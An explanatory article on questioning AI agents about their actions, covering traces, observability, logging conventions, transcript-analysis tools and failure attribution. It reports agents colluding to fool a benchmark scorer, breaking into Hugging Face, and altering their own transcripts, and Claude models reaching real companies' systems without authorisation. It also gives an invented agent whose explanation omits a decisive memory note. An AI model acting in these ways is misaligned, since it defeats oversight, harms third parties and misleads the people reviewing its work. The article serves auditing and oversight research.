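# Asking AI agents why they acted: natural-language questioning and the limits of observability

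## Agents, their records and what counts as an explanation

Natural-language questioning of AI agents is the practice of asking, in ordinary words, why an agent did what it did. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can take an action (such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund) and read the result before choosing the next one. When an action surprises someone, they can have a second language model search the logs of the run and report back, or they can ask the agent's own model. Either way, they get a fluent answer within seconds that usually sounds right, but checking it takes longer. Much of the trouble comes from mistaking a record of what happened, or a plausible account of why it happened, for a true explanation.

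### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this loop works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

An agent's run starts with the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will read for its next step, including standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the surroundings and the user's message. Many models first write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". The model can't run anything itself, so the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the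 context and sends the whole context back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message with no tool call.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin says this reduces cost because the provider can reuse earlier computation. It also helps investigators, because the input to the last step contains the input to every earlier step.

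That stops being true when the context fills up. The harness then replaces the context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue, a step called compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then works from this summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later".

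Some agents also have a memory store, made up of notes or files that are kept outside the context and remain after the session ends. The agent writes to it through a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation for its memory tool, the model requests a file operation and the customer's application carries it out. A later session reads the file into its context, so a sentence from one conversation can appear in another weeks later.

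Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop down compactly. Let $g$ be the goal and $o_0$ what the agent observes at the start. For each step $i$ let $r_i$ be the recorded reasoning, $a_i$ the action and $o_i$ the observation that came back. The trace up to step $t$ is

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_i, a_i, o_i)_{i=1}^{t})$$

and the agent picks its next action according to $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, a probability distribution over actions. (Engineers mostly use "trace" for the structured, time-ordered log of a run, made of nested entries called spans, and "transcript" for the text that the model received and produced.) The tilde is there because models usually sample their output: the same context can lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next.

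Duan and colleagues define $r_i$ as the recorded reasoning "if available". A trace contains only what was recorded, which can be less than the model had in its context. In Codex, for example, OpenAI's server returns the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block. Codex sends the block back with its next request, the server decrypts it, and the model continues from reasoning that the person running the agent cannot read. Codex's compaction also produces an encrypted item. An operator can therefore store every byte that passed through the harness and still be unable to read some of what the model was working from.

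### A refund, and three questions about it

In this invented example, an online shop uses a support agent that may issue refunds up to 30 days after purchase. A customer asks for a refund on a 71-day-old order, and the agent pays out £480. Two items in the agent's context at the time might explain the decision: a note from its memory store telling it to waive the limit for this customer, and the account record, which showed that the customer had shopped there for nine years. The agent had written the note 12 days earlier, based on an email from the customer, when the order was 59 days old and already past the limit. When a manager asks the agent why it made the refund, it cites the customer's nine years with the shop and doesn't mention the note.

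The manager could be after any of three things here, and it is easy to ask for one and receive another.

The question "Why did the agent do this?" is about one action at one step: for example, what made the model issue a refund instead of declining, given everything in its context at that point.

"What triggered it?" is ambiguous. The trigger can be the event that started the run, which was the customer's latest message, or the input that made the difference to one action. That input might be the note and, before that, an email that led to it, which is nearly two weeks old and belongs to a different session.

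Answering "How did the agent's memory change?" means tracing the memory's history: when a note entered the store, what was there before, and what the agent had been reading when it wrote the note. This history gives the note's provenance, meaning its recorded origin and the steps by which it reached the agent. If the harness logged its memory writes, somebody can look this up.

A full and correct answer to the memory question can leave the first question unanswered. Suppose the logs show that the customer asked for the waiver by email, that the agent turned the request into a standing note, and that the note was in the context at the time of the refund. The agent could still be one that is generous to long-standing customers and would have paid without the note. In that case the note would not be the reason for this refund, although the shop would still have a security problem because a customer's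 wish had become something like an instruction.

### Observability

Companies that build monitoring tools for agents call their field observability. IBM's *Why observability is essential for AI agents* defines it as the ability to understand a system's internal state by analysing its external outputs: metrics, events, logs and traces. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term in control theory around 1960 with a stricter meaning. In his sense, a system is observable if its outputs over time uniquely determine its internal state.

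Suppose a system's state is two hidden numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an observer sees only their sum. If neither number ever changes, the observer records 4, 4, 4 and so on whether the state is (1, 3) or (2, 2), and no amount of further logging will tell the two apart. If $b$ halves at every step, the observer records 4, 2.5, 1.75 starting from (1, 3) and 4, 3, 2.5 starting from (2, 2), so two readings are enough to distinguish the starting states.

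For linear systems like this one there is a mechanical test. Write the update as $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$ and the output as $y(t) = Cx(t)$, with $n$ hidden variables, and stack $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ into a matrix. The system is observable exactly when that matrix has rank $n$. The two versions of the example give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & \tfrac{1}{2} \end{pmatrix},$$

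with ranks 1 and 2.

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats the text in the context window as a language model's state. Under that definition, language models are almost trivially observable. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model emits enters the window and pushes the oldest one out, so once the model has emitted enough tokens to fill the window, an observer has seen everything in it. An observer who also saw the starting text knows the state throughout.

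The property fails when the model has a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, both small models by current standards, with 100 different one-token system prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and compared outputs up to 100 tokens long. About 35% of the hidden prompts could lead to identical text in GPT-2, and about 20% could in LLaMA-2-7B. They also built a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B write the same opening as it did under a harmless prompt, then direct the reader to a planted link.

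Those percentages probably don't transfer to a modern agent with pages of instructions, but the structure of the problem does. For anybody who reads only the shop's chat window, the memory note is the same kind of hidden state, and the conversation could look perfectly normal until a late refund came up. A well-chosen input can narrow the possibilities. Optimising the user's prompt to make the hidden prompts easier to tell apart shrank the largest indistinguishable group in GPT-2 to about 1% of the possibilities, though not to a single prompt.

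The analogy with control theory holds for text. Anything the agent reads and the investigator doesn't, whether a system prompt, a memory note or an encrypted block of reasoning, is hidden state in Kálmán's sense. The remedy is to record it in readable form.

The analogy with control theory fails once the agent's full context is available. In the standard control problem, the engineer knows the equations but not the state. A manager with the refund agent's full context has the state, including the note and the account record, but lacks a usable description of how the model turned it into a refund. The model's weights contain that description in a sense, as billions of numbers. Someone who has the weights can run the context through the model again and recover the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The activations add much more state, but they are much harder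 to read and still don't identify which item mattered, which is what the manager asked.

### Record, story, explanation

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds agents, lists what a complete log would contain: every model call, tool call, memory read or write and decision branch, along with execution traces that "link each action to its causal antecedents". The last item overstates what logs can show, at least if "causal" has its usual meaning. Logging software can link the refund to the model call that requested it, and that call to its input text. It can't identify which sentence in the text the refund depended on, so it will link the refund to both the note and the account record. IBM more carefully describes logs of an agent's decisions as useful "without implying access to hidden reasoning".

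A log is often enough to explain what an agent did. IBM gives the example of a retailer whose agent gives customers outdated answers. Engineers follow the trace to the database call that returned the obsolete data, find the faulty dataset, and repair or remove it. They don't need to run an experiment, because the bad answer more or less repeats the bad data and there is no other candidate cause. The refund is harder to explain because two items in the context both support paying it.

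Even a close reading of a trace may not show when an agent recognised its mistake. For *When to Intervene?*, three researchers checked the labels on 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent traces. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without outside help, but 172 of those recoveries contained no step at which the agent observably recognised its mistake. In some of these cases, the agent may never have recognised it. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that switches back and forth between two product pages, then picks the right product and moves on with no sign that it had diagnosed the loop.

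So far, the agent's answer to the manager is only plausible. The customer's long history with the company is a reasonable ground for leniency, the account record confirms that history, and a human clerk might have given the same reason. But none of this shows whether the model would have refused a customer who had joined last month. A plausible account given without access to the real cause, and without intent to deceive, is usually called confabulation. Language models can easily produce such accounts because their training rewards plausible text. How often they do so has to be measured, both for the reasoning they write before acting and for the answers they give afterwards.

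An explanation is true, or "faithful" as researchers generally call it, when the factor it cites made a difference to the action. Without that factor, and with everything else unchanged, the agent would have acted differently, or, since the model samples, would have done so appreciably more often. The manager can test this. If the agent still pays the £480 when the account is three weeks old but declines when the note is removed, then the note explains the payment and the nine years' custom does not. If the agent declines when the account is new but still pays without the note, then its explanation was true and the note, though alarming, had no effect on this occasion.

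The definition has some limitations. If either item would have been sufficient without the other, removing them one at a time changes nothing, and a careless tester will conclude that neither mattered. The definition is also better at ruling out false explanations than at choosing among true ones. Many factors make a difference but aren't what anyone would call a reason. For example, there would have been no refund without a refund tool. An answer can also be true but omit what the questioner most needs. If the note and the long-standing custom both made the model more likely to pay, the agent's reply was correct but incomplete, because it didn't tell the manager that a customer's email had rewritten the shop's policy.

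### Earlier programs that answered "why"

In the 1970s, doctors could type WHY to question MYCIN, a Stanford program that used if–then rules to give advice on infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how it answered in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If a doctor typed WHY when MYCIN asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, it printed the rule it was trying to apply, showing that three conditions were already established and the fourth depended on the doctor's answer. A second WHY gave the larger goal that the rule served. HOW gave the grounds for a condition, which were sometimes the doctor's own reply to an earlier question. MYCIN produced these answers from its rules and a "history tree" of the goals it had pursued, the rules it had tried and the clauses on which they had failed. Printing a rule counted as explaining because the program had actually used that rule.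 In 2004, Ko and Myers described a similar tool for ordinary programs in *Designing the Whyline*. It offered novice-friendly menus of "why did" and "why didn't" questions, and used the program's complete execution history to trace an output back through the data and conditions that led to it. One programmer building a Pac-Man game asked why Pac hadn't shrunk, and learned that Pac had already eaten the big dot, so the ghost wasn't chasing. Across six matched debugging scenarios, the tool cut the time to a diagnosis by a factor of 7.8, though the two studies included only nine programmers. In *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output*, Ko and Myers claim more modestly that their later version for Java finds "one or more possible explanations".

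Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, took a different approach with a simulated fighter pilot. Johnson objected that printing the agent's rules buries people in implementation detail, since a typical mission fired more than 6,000 of them. Johnson's program, Debrief, recalled the situation in which the pilot had made a decision, disconnected the pilot from the flight simulator, and reran the decision with features of the situation removed one at a time. If the pilot chose something else, the missing feature had been significant. Explaining why the pilot started to use its weapons took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to identify which facts about it did. US Naval Reserve pilots who tried the system found the explanations extremely helpful for validating the agent's behaviour. But the simulated pilot often worked out a deleted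 belief again, and Debrief could miss decisions that depended on the absence of something.

MYCIN and the Whyline both based their answers on readable steps, a rule or a line of code. This still works for an agent's harness, where an engineer can trace why the software loaded a given note or why a tool call failed. The refund, however, came from a step with no rule to print. Debrief's method needs only the situation as it stood and a way to run the decision again, but recovering the situation was fiddly even in 1994. Debrief saved the pilot's state only after the pilot had selected an action, which might already have altered that state. If it had, the program went back to the preceding state and searched between the two for one in which the pilot would make the same choice.

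## Recording a run so that it can be questioned later

Debrief had trouble because it saved the simulated pilot's state slightly too late. An agent built on a language model is easier to record, because its harness has to assemble the whole context before each step and can save a copy then. But somebody has to set up the recording before anything goes wrong, and it's hard to guess what people will want to ask after an incident.

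### What to keep

| What to record | Without it, an investigator can't tell |
|---|---|
| The context exactly as sent, at every step | what the agent had in front of it when it acted (and can't rerun the decision) |
| Model version and sampling settings | whether the same model would do the same again, or how often |
| Tool arguments and results | what the agent did and what came back |
| Retrievals, with the identity of each document or note | where a sentence in the context came from |
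| Memory writes, with the text before and after | when the memory changed, and from what to what |
| Approvals, with the details of the approved action | whether a person agreed to this action or to some other one |
| A timestamp for every action | what happened first, particularly when several agents were running |
| Links between agents | which agent's message led another to act |

(Sampling settings, such as the temperature, control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.)

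Recording the prompt exactly as sent matters because the shop may not be able to rebuild it accurately later. The shop might keep its standing instructions in a template file and its notes in a database. If someone has since edited the template, or the agent has overwritten the note, the rebuilt prompt will differ from the one the model read. Compaction causes a similar loss unless the harness keeps the long text as well as the summary that replaced it.

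Approvals are also easy to record badly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers a policy that requires the user to approve a message in advance, naming the recipient and a hash of the attachment (a short fingerprint computed from the file). A log line reading "user confirmed" doesn't prove that the user approved that recipient and that file. If a supervisor at the shop had approved the refund, the record would need to include the order number and the £480 that the supervisor saw on the screen.

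When a system has several agents, complete logs for each one may not be enough to explain a decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, points out that the planning behind a decision can be spread across many agents' contexts and the handoffs between them. No single log then contains all of the planning, so a human reviewer has to reconstruct it.

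### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so that a company can change its monitoring tools without rewriting its software. One of these formats is the span, which is a record of one operation. A span has a start time, an end time, labelled values called attributes, and usually a pointer to the span that contains it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of spans and their attributes.

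These conventions aren't finished. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still marked "Development", and had not officially released a version from it by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing software should not switch to newer names by default. Two services in the same company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other.

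The main span for an agent is `invoke_agent`, which covers one invocation. OpenTelemetry has since split it into a client version, for agents running elsewhere, and an internal version, for agents running in the same process. The `invoke_agent` span contains a span for each model call (usually `chat`), an `execute_tool` span for each tool call, and `retrieval` spans for document searches. Two other spans are `create_agent`, for setting up an agent on a remote service, and the newer `invoke_workflow`, for larger processes.

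Wang reports that the conventions now include memory operations, which were a later addition. A draft code contribution by the developer nagkumar91 (2026) suggests what a memory span might contain: the entry's ID, the search query, whether the entry belongs to a user, an agent or a session, and whether an update merged with the old text or overwrote it. The software leaves out the text itself unless somebody turns that option on. With it off, the shop could find out that its agent had overwritten a note, but not what the old note contained.

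A trace of the refund might look like this, with all the later spans nested inside the first. (The memory span's name is illustrative.)

| Start | Span | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the shop opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | `invoke_agent refunds` | agent's name and version, conversation ID | standing instructions, including the 30-day limit |
| 14:02:07 | `search_memory` | ID of the note found | "Waive the limit for this customer" |
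| 14:02:08 | `chat` | model, temperature, token counts | customer's message, the note, the model's request for the account record |
| 14:02:11 | `execute_tool get_account` | tool's name, duration | nine years of orders |
| 14:02:12 | `chat` | model, temperature, token counts | the full context, the model's request for a refund |
| 14:02:16 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | tool's name, no error | order number, £480, "paid" |
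| 14:02:17 | `chat` | model, reason for stopping | the reply to the customer |

With the default settings, the manager would learn that the agent looked up a note and an account and then called the refund tool, all within ten seconds, but not the amount or what the note contained. The defaults are therefore good for finding slow or broken steps but nearly useless for asking why the agent paid.

The conversation ID links only the messages within one session, and the agent wrote the note in a different session 12 days earlier. Only the note's ID connects the two sessions, and only if the harness recorded it in both.

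Several smaller attributes also help investigators. The conventions distinguish the requested model from the one that answered, because a request for `gpt-4` might go to a dated version such as `gpt-4-0613`. The provider's name is only the recording software's best guess, since some companies pass requests on to models hosted by others. Some providers accept a seed, a number that makes sampling more repeatable but doesn't guarantee an identical result.

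This scheme handles approvals poorly. A commentary by TinyFish notes that the agent's ID, name and version identify the software that ran. They don't record who authorised the agent to act, under what limits, or whether those limits held. An auditor would want to know all of this, so the shop would have to add its own attributes for it.

Connecting all this to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Model providers have also started to help. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic added a trace export, in public beta, covering its main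 programming interface and its managed agents.

### Storage and privacy

Saving the full context at every step gets expensive because each context repeats the one before. If every step adds $m$ tokens, then saving all $n$ contexts in full takes

$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For a run of 200 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the last context is 200,000 tokens long, but the saved copies add up to 20.1 million. At roughly four bytes per token, that's about 80 megabytes instead of 0.8. When each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, as in Codex, the harness can store only the new text at each step, plus a full copy whenever compaction replaces the context.

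The format of the record matters too. Earlier versions of the conventions recorded each message as a separate event. Greptime says long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and correlate, so version 1.37 moved the whole chat history onto the span or into one event.

Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that token counts aren't comparable across providers, which can make cost reports misleading. An investigator who knows what a provider counts can also use the count to check roughly whether the saved record is complete. If the provider reports 40,000 input tokens for a model call and the saved text comes to 25,000, some of the context is probably missing.

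Message text is off by default mainly for privacy. An older version of the specification, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires software that can capture prompts and replies to offer a way to turn capture off, since people may type in sensitive or personal information. Holloran also advises developers to keep prompts out of traces by default, which is reasonable for an ordinary trace because many engineers at a company can usually open it.

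A shop that wants to question its agent later needs the text anyway. It can keep the text in a separate store that fewer people can open, with only a reference in the trace, and delete it after a set time. That time has to be longer than the gap between a cause and its effect. If the shop deleted message text after seven days, the email behind the note would have been gone five days before the refund. (For some systems, legal duties to keep logs also set a minimum.)

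### Reasoning that the provider withholds

Some of the text that shaped a run never reaches the developer in readable form. For Codex, OpenAI returns a readable summary plus an encrypted block. By 2025, Anthropic was similarly returning summaries of its Claude 4 models' thinking, with the full text encrypted in a signature field. Google's Gemini models also returned "thought summaries" and encrypted "thought signatures".

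A developer can save the encrypted text but can't search it, quote it or check the summary against it. According to Greptime's list, version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, so a trace might show that a 60-word summary covers 6,000 tokens of reasoning. The developer would then know how much reasoning was missing, but not what it contained.

Users also cannot record a model's activations when it runs on the provider's servers. If they run an open-weight model themselves, whose weights anyone can download, they can record both the full reasoning and the activations.

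### Gaps in the record of the Hugging Face incident

Much better access doesn't guarantee a complete record. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Many had impossible tasks, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

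This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's customers don't get, and a copy of the main message board. (Most transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.)

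Even so, most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. Some of it was lost in resets of the agents' sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments where they worked. An unknown fraction of the transcripts seemed to stop early.

METR measured the gap by using the message board as a second record. It took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The method can't count anything that appeared in neither record, such as files that agents exchanged through outside services.

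The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time. Without these estimates, they would have had trouble putting the actions of hundreds of agents in order and telling which agent had posted a discovery and which had copied it.

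The agents chose their own names, which also caused confusion. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent, usually one of the main organisers.

Agents had also altered some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, a recorded tool call or its result didn't match what had happened. The automated search that found these transcripts missed some known cases. All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out, because a good enough alteration might leave nothing to find.

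The agents had a motive for this because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, although OpenAI's set-up included no such check. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering. Whenever they stated a purpose in their written reasoning, it was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but the tampering would also have misled a person who read the transcripts later.

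The investigators also couldn't question the agents' main model. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to research after the incident. Saving a model's version number only helps while someone can still run that version. In the published report, OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property, although the private version had more than a hundred.

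### Finding the right transcripts

A company can also have a good record of an incident and fail to look at it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

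Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the transcripts, but the search missed some of them. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

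The wide search is much stronger evidence than the first one, mostly because it depended less on beliefs about which tests had internet access. In these incidents, the instructions were wrong about that. A label such as "internet: off", copied from the test's intended settings, would have repeated the mistake and steered the search away from the transcripts that mattered. The addresses in the tool results showed what the agent had actually reached. The search could still have missed a case if the first stage found no sign of internet access or Claude misjudged what it read.

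### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

OpenAI's main transcripts were stored outside the agents' sandboxes. Some agents found that they could edit or delete the log files inside, and correctly concluded that these weren't the main copies. The message board was more exposed to tampering, because by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that hosted it, and OpenAI didn't copy it until the 20th. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change the board in any important way, partly because they had little reason to, but can't rule it out.

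In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that can tamper with the evidence. The agent chooses whether to take an authorised action or commit a violation, and how much effort to put into hiding a violation. The company that trains it audits at random and penalises the violations it detects.

A simplified version of the condition for deterrence goes as follows. Let $g$ be the agent's gain from the violation, $k(c)$ the cost to the agent of concealment $c$, $d(c)$ the chance that an audit still detects the violation after that concealment, and $S$ the penalty. The agent stays honest if the audit probability $q$ satisfies

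$$q \ge \frac{1}{S}\,\max_c \frac{g-k(c)}{d(c)}.$$

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. If concealment reduces the agent's gain by 4 and leaves each audit a 5% chance of detection, the company has to audit $6/(0.05 \times 1{,}000) = 12\%$ of runs. Raising the penalty to 10,000 reduces this to 1.2%. The company writes the agent's training objective, so in principle it can make the penalty as large as it likes and audit very few runs.

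Suppose the agent can erase the evidence completely at a cost of 6. It keeps a net gain of 4 and runs no risk, because $d(c) = 0$. The fraction is infinite, so neither a bigger penalty nor auditing every run will help. The company has to make erasure cost more than 10, remove the means of erasure, or reduce the gain, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping when a task turns out to be impossible.

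Gans and Holden also find that more auditing leads the agents that still misbehave to hide it better, so a company that audits more can catch a smaller share of violations. A falling catch rate could therefore mean fewer violations or better-hidden ones.

In their model, the Hugging Face attack resulted from a weak penalty and the timing of the check, not from lost evidence. The worst an agent expected was disqualification, which is no loss on a task it can't complete anyway. OpenAI had also fixed the scoring method in advance, so the agents stood to gain by finding out about it. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but this wasn't enough on its own to deter them.

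This is theory, and it assumes that an agent weighs penalties and risks correctly. Gans and Holden note that a penalty on paper doesn't necessarily change what an agent prefers. But an investigator who only wants to find out what happened can't rely on the only record of a run if the agent could have rewritten it, whatever the agent's incentives were.

A separate process should write the log, to a place where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives its lowest grade to an agent's report on itself. People can alter logs too, and the paper recommends logs in which any later rewriting breaks a cryptographic proof. Whoever keeps the log regularly publishes a fingerprint computed from all the entries so far, and anyone can later check that the old entries still produce it.

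Such a log protects entries only after they have been recorded. The altered tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts were false from the start, and a tamper-proof log would have preserved them unchanged. Catching false entries requires a second record from another source, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* observes that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default. The shop does have one for its refunds, because its payment company keeps a ledger that the agent can't edit. If the trace showed £48 where the ledger showed £480, the manager would know not to trust the trace.

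## Putting questions to the record through a language model

The manager could read the record of one refund in a few minutes, but other agents run for hundreds of steps, and a company may have thousands of runs to search. A query layer is a language-model interface that does the searching and reading. Someone asks a question in ordinary words, and the software turns it into a database query that selects spans or transcripts. A language model then reads them and writes an answer with links to the passages it used.

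The model that reads the record usually isn't the one that acted. Like a human investigator, it sees only what the harness saved. (Putting the question to the agent's own model is a different method, with different problems.)

### How Docent works

Docent is a tool for analysing agent transcripts, made by the AI research lab Transluce. A coding agent can answer questions about a folder of logs without Docent by writing its own scripts. But Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that the agent may parse the data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions or choose examples that fit a misleading story, and that a reader can't see these problems in the finished answer. Transluce's remedy is the Analysis Plan, which sets out the whole analysis as steps that a person can inspect.

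The user tells a coding agent such as Claude Code what they want to know, and the agent writes a short Python script. Docent then displays the script's steps on a web page. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two main kinds of steps, query steps and reading steps.

A query step uses DQL, a read-only subset of the database language SQL. Suppose the manager wants to know how often the agent pays refunds on orders older than 30 days, and whether it had read a memory note first. The plan might start with this query:

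```sql
SELECT transcripts.id AS transcript
FROM agent_runs
JOIN transcripts ON transcripts.agent_run_id = agent_runs.id
WHERE CAST(agent_runs.metadata_json->>'order_age_days' AS INTEGER) > 30
ORDER BY transcripts.id
```

This query lists the transcripts of all requests about orders more than 30 days old. No language model runs at this point, so the same query on the same data gives the same result. The query works only if the shop saved the order's age with each run.

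A reading step then passes each row to a language model in a separate call. If the query finds 200 transcripts, the model gets the same prompt 200 times with a different transcript each time: "Did the agent pay? Had it read a note from its memory store? Quote the note." The user can require fixed answers, such as yes or no, and citations for any free text. Another query step can count the answers, or gather all 200 into one row so a single model call can sort them into groups.

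Transluce demonstrated this by looking for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent programming tasks from GitHub. It queried for 200 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, then had GPT-5.5 read each one and rate it for suspicious behaviour. Transluce says it found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

Docent can hold the reading steps until the user approves them, so the user can fix a bad prompt before 200 model calls go out. It's also worth checking what the model will see. By default it gets a run's messages but none of its metadata, so it might have to guess an order's age even when the query selected the order by age. Transluce notes that a step can cite only what went directly into it. If the last step reads 200 short summaries, its citations lead to those summaries, and the user has to follow the plan back to the transcripts.

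### Chat assistants in monitoring software

Other companies offer a similar search through a chat panel in the software that engineers already use to look at traces. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers LangSmith Chat, formerly called Polly. Its suggested questions for a single trace include "Why did this run fail?" and "What took the most time in this trace?" The software can answer the question about time by subtracting timestamps, but the trace may not contain the reason for the failure.

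Splunk invites users of its AI Assistant to ask, "Why did the agent take this action?" The assistant's answers cite the traces and sessions they draw on. Splunk warns that the assistant "can be wrong" and tells users to confirm anything it says before shipping a change based on it. That's sensible advice, but Splunk also promotes the assistant to product managers and business owners who haven't learned to use the trace viewer, and they are probably the users least able to tell when a cited trace doesn't support the answer.

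### What the record can settle

The manager could put all of these questions to a query layer:

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Can the record settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the agent pay, and on which order? | the refund tool's arguments, checked against the payment company's ledger | yes |
| When did it write the note? | the timestamp on the memory write | yes, if the harness logged the write |
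| Did it read the note before it looked up the account? | the order of the spans | yes |
| How often does it pay late refunds? | a count across runs | yes, if the search finds them all |
| Was the customer frustrated? | somebody's reading of the messages | partly, since readers may disagree |
| Why did it pay this time? | what it would have done without the note, or with a newer account | no |

People can easily move from the earlier questions in the table to the last one without noticing. Suppose the manager asks why the agent paid the £480. A careful answer might say that the agent retrieved a note telling it to waive the limit for this customer, looked up the account, found nine years of orders and issued the refund. Each part is true and can be supported by citing a span.

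If the manager asks for something shorter, the model might write, "After reading a note telling it to waive the limit, the agent issued the refund." This is still true, but it omits the account record, and "after" suggests that the note caused the refund. One more edit gives "The agent issued the refund because its memory told it to waive the limit." The citation is still the same, and anyone who opens it will find the note with the instruction to waive the limit, retrieved nine seconds before the payment.

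The record supports the note's existence, wording and timing, but not the causal claim made with "because". The same trace fits "because the customer had shopped there for nine years" equally well.

Searching more runs helps somewhat. Say the plan finds 200 late requests. The agent had a waiver note for 10 of them and paid 9. It had no note for the other 190 and paid 12. The difference between 90% and 6% makes the note a likely cause. But the agent may have written its notes for the most loyal customers, or the ones who argued hardest, and it might have paid those people anyway. The manager could compare customers with similar histories, although ten notes are too few to show much. To find out whether the note caused this refund, somebody has to run the step again without it.

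### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Researchers have measured how well models do a related job that is easier to score. They give a model the record of a run and ask it to find the mistake.

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. A model's answer counts as correct only if it names that exact step. TRAIL, also from 2025, contains 148 traces of research and programming tasks, in which annotators marked 841 errors of 21 kinds. A model has to find every error and identify its kind.

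Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on Who&When by simply prompting them. For TRAIL, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested Sauron, a system from Scale AI in which a model searches the trace in small pieces. The highest scores in these tests were:

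| Runs | Size of the set | What counts | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 126 runs, about 9 steps each | the exact step | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
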